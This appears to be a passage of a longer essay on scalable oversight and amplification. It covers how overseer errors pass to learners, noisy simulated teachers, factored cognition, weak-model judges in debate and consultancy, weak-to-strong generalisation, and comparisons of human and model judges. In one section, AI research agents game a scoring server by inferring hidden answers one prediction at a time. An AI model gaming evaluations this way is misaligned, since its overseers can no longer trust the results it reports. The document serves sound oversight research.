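### Why training removes random errors and keeps systematic ones

X trains by predicting the answers it receives. Because the permutation keeps changing, X has to learn a rule that fits as many examples as possible. Random errors follow no rule, so if H errs at random on 1% of cubes, the correct way to cube a permutation still fits 99% of the examples, and no other rule comes close. X could in theory memorise the bad examples, but each one leaves the training data after about ten uses.

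If X reproduced every error, the failure rate would climb with each doubling, from 1% for cubes to 3% for seventh powers, 7% for 15th powers, 14% for 31st powers and 27% for 63rd powers. If X instead learns to cube correctly despite the bad examples, a seventh power fails only when H makes a new mistake on it, which happens 1% of the time. X can average out those errors too, over thousands of examples, so the rate of wrong training answers stays near 1% at every level.

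The benefit depends on how X gives its answers. A model trained on noisy data learns to assign some probability to wrong answers. If 73% of its training answers are right and the rest are scattered over 63 wrong elements, each wrong element gets less than half a percent of the probability. A model that outputs its most probable answer will then be right nearly every time, while one that samples answers in proportion to their probability will reproduce the 27% error rate. The same is true of H', so random mistakes by H may disappear before they reach X.

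None of this removes a systematic error. Suppose a bug makes H skip the last step of its rule for odd powers, the extra application of σ. H then returns σ² when asked for σ³. For σ⁷, it combines two of these results and returns σ⁴, and for σ⁶³ it returns σ³². In general, H rounds the exponent down to the nearest power of two, so only its answers for the powers 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 are correct, apart from coincidences.

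X would learn the buggy overseer's rule at least as easily as the correct one, because every example fits it. Three copies of H would vote for it unanimously, and the training process wouldn't expose the error either. In the 2018 set-up, the puzzles grow whenever X predicts at least 85% of the stored answers. Random errors in much more than 15% of those answers would keep X on the smallest puzzles, and an experimenter would soon notice. But the buggy overseer's answers are perfectly predictable, so X would progress to full-sized puzzles and get most of them wrong. Only a comparison with the correct answers would reveal the problem, and those aren't available for a real transit question.

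X can learn an error even if H doesn't always make it. If H gives the same wrong answer to a recognisable type of question 60% of the time, that answer becomes the most probable one, and X may give it every time.

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trains on a weaker model's answers, has found that the student often outperforms its teacher, as X did in Möhn's experiment. But the student can also learn to mimic the teacher's limitations, a failure that Burns and colleagues observed in 2023 and several later studies examined, according to *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting*. A strong student may even be better at this mimicry, since it can pick up subtler patterns in the teacher's mistakes.

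### Simulated teachers with several kinds of error

Researchers in preference learning have scripted more varied errors. A teacher compares two short clips of behaviour, such as a simulated robot trying to walk, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict the teacher's choices, and the robot then learns to earn a high reward from that model. Amplification with a learned reward function would work similarly, with the amplified system as the teacher.

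Early experiments replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, which the simulator can calculate. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and built a set of teachers with different flaws. They start by giving each clip a score. For a clip A that lasts n steps and earns reward r_t at step t, the score is

V(A) = γⁿ⁻¹r₁ + γⁿ⁻²r₂ + … + γrₙ₋₁ + rₙ

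The number γ is at most 1 and controls how short-sighted the teacher is. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end of the clip counts for only 35% of its value, which imitates someone who mainly remembers how the clip finished. The teacher then prefers A to another clip B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βV(A)) / [exp(βV(A)) + exp(βV(B))]

β controls how consistently the teacher picks the clip with the higher score. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the higher score. At values in between, it makes most of its errors on close comparisons. With β = 1, it picks the better of two clips 73% of the time when their scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

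Three further settings are not part of the formula. The teacher skips a comparison if both clips earn less than a minimum reward, since neither shows the desired behaviour. It calls the clips equal if their total rewards are close enough. It also reverses its answer with probability ε to simulate a mistake.

Two imaginary ten-step clips show how the teachers differ. The robot earns 1 for each step it walks and nothing for any other step. In clip A, it walks for six steps and then falls, earning 6. In clip B, it struggles for five steps and then walks for five, earning 5.

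| Teacher | Setting | Response to the two clips |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No flaws | Always prefers A |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Prefers A 73% of the time |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Prefers A 90% of the time |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Always prefers B, which scores 4.1 to A's 3.1 |
| Equal | A threshold for ties | Calls them equal if the threshold is above 1 |
| Skipping | A minimum total | Discards the comparison if the minimum is above 6 |

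Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one flaw so they could see its effect separately. They tested two training methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods generally learned well from teachers whose labels were correct, including those that skipped comparisons or declared ties. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, ties and skips even worked better than perfect choices. A forced choice between two nearly identical clips probably gives the reward model little information. Both methods often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers.

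A 10% rate of random mistakes probably did so much harm because the reward model had too little data to average them out. X trains on millions of answers, but preference learning aims to ask the teacher as little as possible, so the reward model has fewer examples in which to find the pattern. Amplification has the same weakness in H', which learns from only some thousands of calls to H. An experimenter who wanted to use real people would want even fewer calls.

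*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences that came after those Lee and colleagues tested, still uses B-Pref's scripted oracle, equal and mistaken teachers. In *RIME*, the equal teacher calls two clips tied when their rewards differ by less than a tenth of the average reward the robot currently earns over the length of a clip, so it ignores larger differences as the robot improves.

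### AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators

None of these experiments compared a scripted teacher with a real one. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) did so for language models that learn to follow instructions from annotators, who choose the better of two replies to an instruction. Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap simulation of the annotators so that researchers could develop training methods on it and then use the best ones with people.

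The first stand-in for the human annotators was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It agreed with them 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (66%). But its choices were too consistent, and it gave misleading results about over-optimisation, in which a model scores higher and higher with the reward model while the quality of its replies gets worse.

Dubois and colleagues therefore made the simulation less consistent. To imitate disagreement between people, they created 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model, the wording and format of the prompt, the examples in it and the number of comparisons per request. They also reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate one person's inconsistency. With these changes, the simulation reproduced the over-optimisation seen with human feedback, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

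This also weakens Christiano's argument that a 1% failure rate would do little harm in reinforcement learning. Rare random failures barely change the average reward when the overseer gives it directly. But when a reward model learns from the overseer's choices, random errors in those choices can cause it to make consistent errors, such as overrating one style of reply. The policy trained on its rewards is then reinforced for producing such replies.

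For the main test, the researchers ran each of a range of training methods twice. One version trained on simulated choices and was judged by the simulated annotators, while the other trained on 10,000 human comparisons and was judged by people. The two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. That figure includes some existing models that the researchers hadn't trained, for which only the judging differed. Without those, the correlation was 0.94.

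This is good evidence that a noisy stand-in can show which training method will work best with people. But it applies to everyday instructions, such as explaining the causes of the Great Depression or suggesting toys for imaginative play. People can at least form an opinion on these by reading two replies, whereas amplification is for questions where they can't.

### Errors that depend on the question

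All these scripts let an experimenter control how often an overseer errs and how randomly. B-Pref's noisy teacher also errs more on close comparisons, and its short-sighted teacher is consistently wrong about clips that start well and end badly. But even these teachers use the correct reward at every step, and none simulates an overseer who misunderstands what the robot is doing or prefers a gait because it looks more natural.

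The random reversals in AlpacaFarm and in B-Pref's mistaken teacher don't depend on the question, which limits the harm they can do. If annotators prefer one model's replies a fraction w of the time, reversing 25% of their choices changes that fraction to 0.25 + 0.5w. A model that won 70% of comparisons now wins 60%, and one that won 60% now wins 55%. Every score moves towards 50% but the order stays the same, so Dubois and colleagues left the reversals out when they ranked models. A bias towards long replies, by contrast, could put a worse model ahead of a better one, and collecting more comparisons would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

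For amplification, the average error rate can therefore be a poor guide. One overseer might err at random on 1% of decisions, while another always mishandles a type of question that makes up 1% of decisions. If those questions are scattered evenly, both overseers spoil about 27% of calculations that take 31 decisions. Voting and distillation can remove most of the first overseer's errors but none of the second's. A planner who never thinks to ask about disruption during construction errs like the second overseer, and X would learn to leave out that question too.

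## How does a language model play the overseer?

Experimenters can give a language model the overseer's job by describing it in ordinary English, even when nobody could write a rule for splitting the question. But nobody knows in advance whether the model will split the question well.

### One question at two levels

Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial from Ought, give the whole procedure in a few dozen lines of code. The code sends a language model three kinds of request:

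1. Write two to five subquestions that would help answer this question, each understandable on its own.
2. Answer this subquestion. (Each one goes out as a separate request.)
3. Answer the original question, using these subquestions and answers as background.

All the requests go to the same model, by default GPT-3, so one model plays both the overseer, H, and the learner, X. The model doesn't train on the results, so this is amplification without distillation.

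The tutorial's example is "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" Creatine is a supplement that many athletes take. Asked directly, the model answered only that creatine had improved cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With one level of subquestions, it produced the following:

| Subquestion | Answer, shortened |
|---|---|
| What is creatine? | An organic acid that helps supply energy to cells, mainly in muscles |
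| What is cognition? | Acquiring knowledge through thought, experience and the senses |
| How does creatine affect cognition? | The evidence is mixed: some studies found better memory and reaction time, others no significant effect |
| What are its benefits for cognition? | It improves cognition in people with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease, and in healthy adults |
| What are its side effects on cognition? | Research is inconclusive: some studies suggest an improvement, others found no significant effect |

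The model then answered that some studies had found better memory and reaction time while others had found no effect, and that the effect might vary between individuals.

With two levels, each subquestion goes through the same three steps. Before answering "How does creatine affect cognition?", the model might ask whether creatine improves memory and whether it improves reaction time, answer both, and combine the results. Its final answer with two levels was that the effect was inconclusive, since some studies had found a benefit in healthy adults and others had not. If the model always writes five subquestions, one level takes 7 requests, two levels take 37 and three take 187.

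The amplified answers are more careful than the direct one, but splitting the question probably contributed little to this. The third subquestion restates the original, and the one-level answer repeats the reply to it almost word for word. Asking the model the same question twice in slightly different words might have worked as well. The last reply mentions no side effects, and the fourth is much more confident about healthy adults than the third. None of the subquestions is about which trials exist, how many people took part or how much creatine they took, which is where a person researching the question would probably start.

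*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies the same idea to very long inputs. A model writes code that splits the input and calls the model again on each piece.

### What the program had guaranteed

In permutation powering, H always gets a sixth power right if X gets both third powers right. A language model, however, can get a question wrong even when it can answer every subquestion correctly. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a measurement by Press and colleagues that put the rate of such errors at around 40% in 2022. Having the model write and answer follow-up questions reduced the rate, which is a good argument for splitting questions.

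The creatine procedure is also less flexible than the hand-written rule. It asks all the subquestions at once, so none of them can depend on an earlier answer. In the sixth-power example, H could ask for σ³(8) only after X had answered 8 to the first subquestion. The tutorial leaves it as an exercise to let the model choose its subquestions one at a time.

The model also answers each subquestion without seeing the question it came from. When asked "What is cognition?", for example, it isn't told that the answer should help with a question about a supplement. One benefit, according to *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, is that the model has less opportunity to rely on misleading details of the original question without mentioning them.

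Using one model as both overseer and learner removes a safeguard. Christiano and colleagues wanted a human overseer partly to bring judgement that the learner, X, lacked. If GPT-3 has learned something false about creatine, it can build the falsehood into a subquestion, repeat it in the answer and accept it when combining the results. The overseer and the learner then make the same mistake, and nothing in the procedure would reveal it.

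Having the model check its own work is not enough. Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried this on a problem about sharing 96 cookies among 16 people. The model gave the correct answer, 6, a 7% chance of being right. When shown the full working, it raised this to 32%. When it checked the four steps of the working separately, it gave them chances of 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%, which multiply to 18%, although all four were correct. Today's models would solve this problem easily, but on problems that are hard for them, doubts about each step will still combine into a larger doubt about the whole answer. In EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, an experiment with nested expressions, the model made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper.

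### People and models in the same workspace

Ought designed its software so that either a person or a model could do the same task. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists several of these tools, including Patchwork, which splits questions recursively. Ought built Patchwork as the foundation for a multi-user web app with automation. Its 2022 library, the Interactive Composition Explorer, can run the creatine procedure in "machine", "human" or "augmented" mode. In augmented mode, a person sees the model's answer as a default and can replace it. An experimenter could therefore switch between a person and the model at one step, keep the rest of the procedure fixed, and see what changes.

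Reppert and colleagues, also at Ought, instead had a human developer design how the task was split into steps. The model carried out the steps and made only occasional choices of its own. The developer started with a simple split, ran it on research papers with known correct answers, found the step that failed, and split that step further.

One task was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. In the first version, a program picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and the model answered from it. The answers were correct for 71% of the 48 trials. The other 14 trials had all used a placebo, but in each case the program had picked a paragraph that didn't make this clear.

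The developers added two methods. The first imitated their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, describing what each received, and deciding whether any of it was a placebo. The second applied the question to each paragraph in the paper and combined the answers. Together they reached 98%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the second. A simple search for words such as "placebo" reached 94%.

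The split that copied human reasoning barely helped, while the one that worked would be tedious for a person to do. A model can easily read every paragraph separately, so the best split for a model may work poorly for people, and vice versa.

Keywords were much less useful for describing the placebo, where they scored 10%. The developers' split raised accuracy on that task from 25% to 65%, though they tested it on only 20 papers. On questions about language-processing research, accuracy rose from 38% to 69%.

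These improvements depended on having the correct answers, which aren't available for the transit question. Without those answers, the developers couldn't have known that the first version had missed 14 placebos.

### Making a capable model stand for a limited person

Amplification is for questions the human overseer can't answer alone. If the stand-in can already answer them, the experiment doesn't test whether the learner's help makes up for the overseer's limits. Experimenters therefore handicap the stand-in, usually in one of four ways.

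| Restriction | What it imitates | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model as overseer or judge | A person less capable than the AI | The model may be worse at solving problems but just as good at judging answers, or too weak to follow an argument that a person could |
| Hidden source text | A person without the time or access to read everything | The model may know the facts from its training |
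| No tools, or no written reasoning | A person in a hurry, or one who can't run the code | The model may work out the answer without writing down any steps |
| An assigned belief, stated in the prompt | A person who starts with an opinion | The model may drop the belief at once, or keep it only because the prompt requires it |

In most experiments with these restrictions, the language model replaces a judge, who only decides whether an answer is right. These experiments cover the last part of the overseer's work, weighing what others have said, but not choosing the subquestions.

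### Weak judges in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weak models as "stand-ins for human judges" and tested several restrictions at once. The four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also played the debaters in the main tests. All of these models are now long out of date. The judges chose between two answers to questions from nine datasets, either alone, after a debate, or after a consultancy. In a consultancy, a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

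Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Comparing debate with judging alone is more informative, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can easily make judges less accurate.

In three of the datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped every judge there except Gemma 7B. But all four judges did better with the article than with debate, so debate only partly made up for a handicap that the experiment had created. A real overseer may face the same handicap if the text is too long to read.

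The judges also had some access to the hidden text in two ways. First, one dataset, BoolQ, asks factual questions about Wikipedia articles, and the judges probably knew many of the answers already. Second, the judges had a program that marked each of the debaters' quotations as genuine or not. In earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, verified quotations seemed to help judges more than the arguments did. A person judging claims about a future transit system would have no program to verify most of those claims.

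When the judge and the debaters had the same information, debate improved GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's, and lowered that of Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to benefit, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage to overcome because it was judging copies of itself. If so, only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro could stand in for a person who is less able than the debaters but can still follow them.

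Letting the judge reason in writing before it answered did not help and often made it less accurate. The researchers suspect that the judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments. A person in a hurry would presumably do better with more time, so forbidding the judge to reason in writing is a doubtful way to imitate one.

They also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. This may be partly because the models were probably trained on far more question answering than debate judging.

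In a version closer to real training, the consultant argued for whichever answer it would have chosen itself. The judge agreed with the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. If those verdicts had been used as rewards, they would have reinforced the consultant's mistakes. Debate was better at exposing wrong answers, but the judge also rejected more right ones.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

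Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this use directly, with newer models, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The verdict could serve as a reward in training, although the researchers didn't train anything on it. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution. In debate, a critic also says whether it agrees and why. The critic is another copy of the strong model and can take either side. The judge sees everything the debaters see.

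The researchers chose tasks that a computer can mark, and scored the judges by macro-F1. For each kind of verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%.

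| Task | Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic, in points | How often the judge checked claims itself, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
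| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

The critic clearly helped three of the five judges. Those three approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This helps training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

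Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Their critic, gpt-oss-120B, solves more problems than their judge, gpt-oss-20B, but it was little or no better at assessing solutions.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal on the same experiments, describes a problem about building a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program refused to build the tree only if s was less than n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the whole tree has n points and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has at least one. With three points, the total can't be below 5, yet the program accepted a total of 3. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum,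 the judge worked it out again, traced the failing case and rejected the program.

In another example, a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The critic spotted this, but gpt-oss-20B replied that the code handled 0 as a special case. The code had no such line, yet the judge dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence.

Like a good subquestion, a good objection replaces a hard question with an easier one. Here, "Is this program correct?" became "Can three points give a total of 3?", which a weaker judge can settle. The critic found this smaller question, but in amplification the overseer would have to think of it.

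The critic's first message accounted for the whole benefit. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairs where debate helped. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same improvement.

The size of the effect depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt for the first pair in the table encouraged scepticism, which led the judge to reject many correct solutions in consultancy. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved, debate stayed about the same, and the benefit from the critic fell by about half, from 14.0 points to 7.3.

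Five pairs are also too few to separate the two conditions. Both held in the three pairs where the critic helped, and both failed in the other two. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a judge has a good critic but doesn't check its claims, a position a person could easily be in.

### A small model as the supervisor

Another group of experiments replaces the person who provides training answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model to label examples for a much larger one. The small model doesn't split questions or get any help, so the setup resembles the distillation half of amplification with an unreliable overseer.

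The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

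If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the comparison model scores 90%, the large model has recovered half of the gap.

When a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 labelled data for GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance on standard language tasks and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the supervisor. Results were much worse on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the task most like supplying value judgements.

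These supervisors' errors depended on the question, as a person's would, so the large model could in principle have learned them. But larger models copied fewer of the small model's errors than medium-sized models did. Burns and colleagues suggest that a model's errors may be hard for other models to imitate. Further tests with artificial errors supported this, as the large model did better the harder the errors were to imitate.

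"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists how easily a learner can imitate its overseer's errors as the first important difference between using a small model as the overseer and using a human. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. A large model has had no similar practice at predicting GPT-2's mistakes. If a human planner always forgets about disruption during construction, a learner might pick up that habit far more easily than it would a small model's errors.

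The other difference they stress is that the large model's training text probably already contained much of the relevant knowledge. It included human discussion of simple science questions, for example, so the weak labels only had to bring that knowledge out. No text contains superhuman answers to the transit question, and such knowledge might be harder to bring out. The researchers did get good results when AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a vision model that had not previously been trained on labelled images, which makes this concern somewhat less serious, at least for images.

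Both differences probably make the results look better than they would be with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues proposed checking this by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

### Automated research on the same set-up

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic report, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a half-billion-parameter one. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better.

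Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so their result partly reflects trial and error on that test. One agent trained models from different random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

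The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks, checking mathematics and checking computer code. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the larger model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate there.

Wen and colleagues also tried one successful method in Anthropic's production training, with Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They blame this result on the weak preferences they got from the model before training, and think a better way of eliciting them might have worked. More generally, they say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents were working with.

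The small supervisor is one of those models. The method that did so little in production had recovered 78% of the gap in the original tests. It estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, partly from how confident the supervisor was. People don't normally attach a probability to each label, and they can be confidently wrong, so the method would have to learn a different pattern of errors before it could work with a human supervisor.

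## Do language models judge as people do in the same experiment?

No published amplification experiment seems to have compared how well a person and a language model, each acting as overseer, split the same questions into subquestions. Ought's 2022 library made such a test possible by letting either a person or a model carry out each step. The comparison matters because, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* says, amplification and related methods "all bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail".

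The closest evidence comes from experiments in which both people and models acted as judges, so it is relevant to how the overseer, H, weighs subanswers but not to how H chooses subquestions.

### People and models reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, with one true statement in each pair. In a pair about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the first statement is that the United States banned it, which held back an existing market. The second is that the United States funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. Someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the second.

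Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The human judges, recruited online, agreed not to look anything up. They gave their general view of the topic, chose between the two statements, read one debate and chose again. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of judges whose general view was right and judges whose general view was wrong. In the consultancy version, the judge questioned a single copy of Claude that argued for one of the statements, which could be true or false.

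Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Nineteen changed from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate group.

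Guessing would be right half the time, so with only 92 people, a score of 57.6% could easily be luck. But another 232 people read debates in the same way before discussing them with other judges. Together, the 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is very unlikely to result from guessing. The benefit of debate is therefore probably closer to 10 points than to 16.

The models judged every debate twice, once with each side's arguments first. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .068). Claude Sonnet 4 also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

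### Allowing for the models' head start

The main weakness of this comparison is that the models started out far more accurate than the people, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data. A judge that is already right 93% of the time can't improve by 16 points, however well it follows the arguments.

One way to allow for this is to count separately the mistakes each judge corrected and the right answers it abandoned. Carro and colleagues report how often judges changed their minds in each direction, so these counts are easy to work out.

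| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3%, 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9%, 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
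| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

By this measure, most of the models responded to debate about as well as the people did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, but a group that started at 41.3% and changed its answers at GPT-4o's rates would have finished at 56%, almost level with the people. Even at Claude Sonnet 4's rates, it would have improved to 47%. The paper's title, which contrasts humans who correct their judgements with weaker models that don't, therefore seems too strong for these five models.

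However, the models' correction rates are each based on only 14 to 30 mistakes, and the same question can count twice. The questions a model gets wrong are also not typical. They may be the hardest ones, or ones where the "true" statement is doubtful, since no subject experts checked the statements.

Small open models did badly in a different way. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 27.3% of the time when that argument came second. An experimenter who used Gemma as a stand-in and always put the honest side first would have concluded that it was an acceptable judge.

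### Assigning a belief to the model

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the head start by assigning the models beliefs. The instructions stated the true general view of the topic in half the runs and the false one in the other half, and told the model to respond "authentically from this perspective". This lowered the five commercial models' starting accuracy to 50–54%. After debate, GPT-4o improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, while the other three barely changed.

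| Judge | True general view: accuracy before and after | False general view: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7%, 70.2% | 20.0%, 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9%, 94.9% | 17.7%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0%, 100% | 3.5%, 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0%, 100% | 6.1%, 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4%, 99.5% | 16.7%, 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4%, 93.4% | 13.1%, 8.1% |

The people with the false view improved most, but the groups of 47 and 45 people are too small for either change to be statistically significant on its own.

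Assigning beliefs to the models makes their average starting scores similar to people's, but the models still start out differently. Most of the people knew little about these topics and held their views loosely. People with the false view reported an average confidence of 61 before the debate, compared with 77 to 96 for the models assigned that view. People's general views matched their choice of statement about 67% of the time, compared with about 87% for the models.

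The instructions also required the model to keep to its assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions. GPT-5.2, for example, corrected 13 of its 30 mistakes when it had no assigned belief, but when assigned the false belief, it gave up 28 of its 33 initially right answers after reading the debates. It probably used the false side's arguments to play its part more consistently. If so, this condition mostly measures role-playing, which the human judges were not doing.

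Confidence also predicted accuracy better in people than in models. People who reported confidence of at least 75 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Models assigned a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A human overseer's doubts could therefore help decide which answers to recheck, but a stand-in with an assigned belief would misrepresent how well that works.

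### Judges who can't see the source

Experimenters can also remove a model's advantage in prior knowledge by asking about a text the judge hasn't read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions with two possible answers about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could see.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
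| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate improved accuracy by 28 points for both human and model judges. People were more accurate in all three conditions, and consultancy helped them three times as much as it helped the model. An experimenter who had tested only the model would have ranked the three conditions correctly but wrongly concluded that consultancy, with its single adviser, helps people little.

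These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Carro and colleagues, who suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. A judge who hasn't read the story can learn what happened from the debaters' verified quotations. The human judges also had more preparation. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. The study took more than a thousand hours of their time. People who oversee an AI system for a living would probably be more like these judges than like volunteers who read one debate.

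Each debater produced 16 drafts of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges still did well when a model had picked the debaters' arguments, which is encouraging for experiments with stand-ins. Picking more persuasive arguments for consultants, however, made the model judges less accurate, because it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

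### The same accuracy on different questions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared people and models on COVID-19, a subject people have strong opinions about. They had 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. Over 448 sessions, debate improved the people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

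GPT-4o as the judge scored 69.8% after debate, almost exactly the same as the human judges did. The researchers then gave it personas that matched those judges in age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With these, it scored 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues think this suggests that such judges could be useful for supervising advanced models.

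GPT-4o judges look less promising as stand-ins for people. When the researchers compared verdicts on the same debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but they didn't make its verdicts after debate any more like those of the people it was imitating. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

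Two judges who are each right 70% of the time may fail on different claims, and that difference could change the result of an amplification experiment. If people go wrong mainly on claims that touch on their politics, a learner will get wrong training answers on those claims. A stand-in that makes just as many mistakes, but on other claims, won't reproduce the problem.

### Rating speeches that have no right answer

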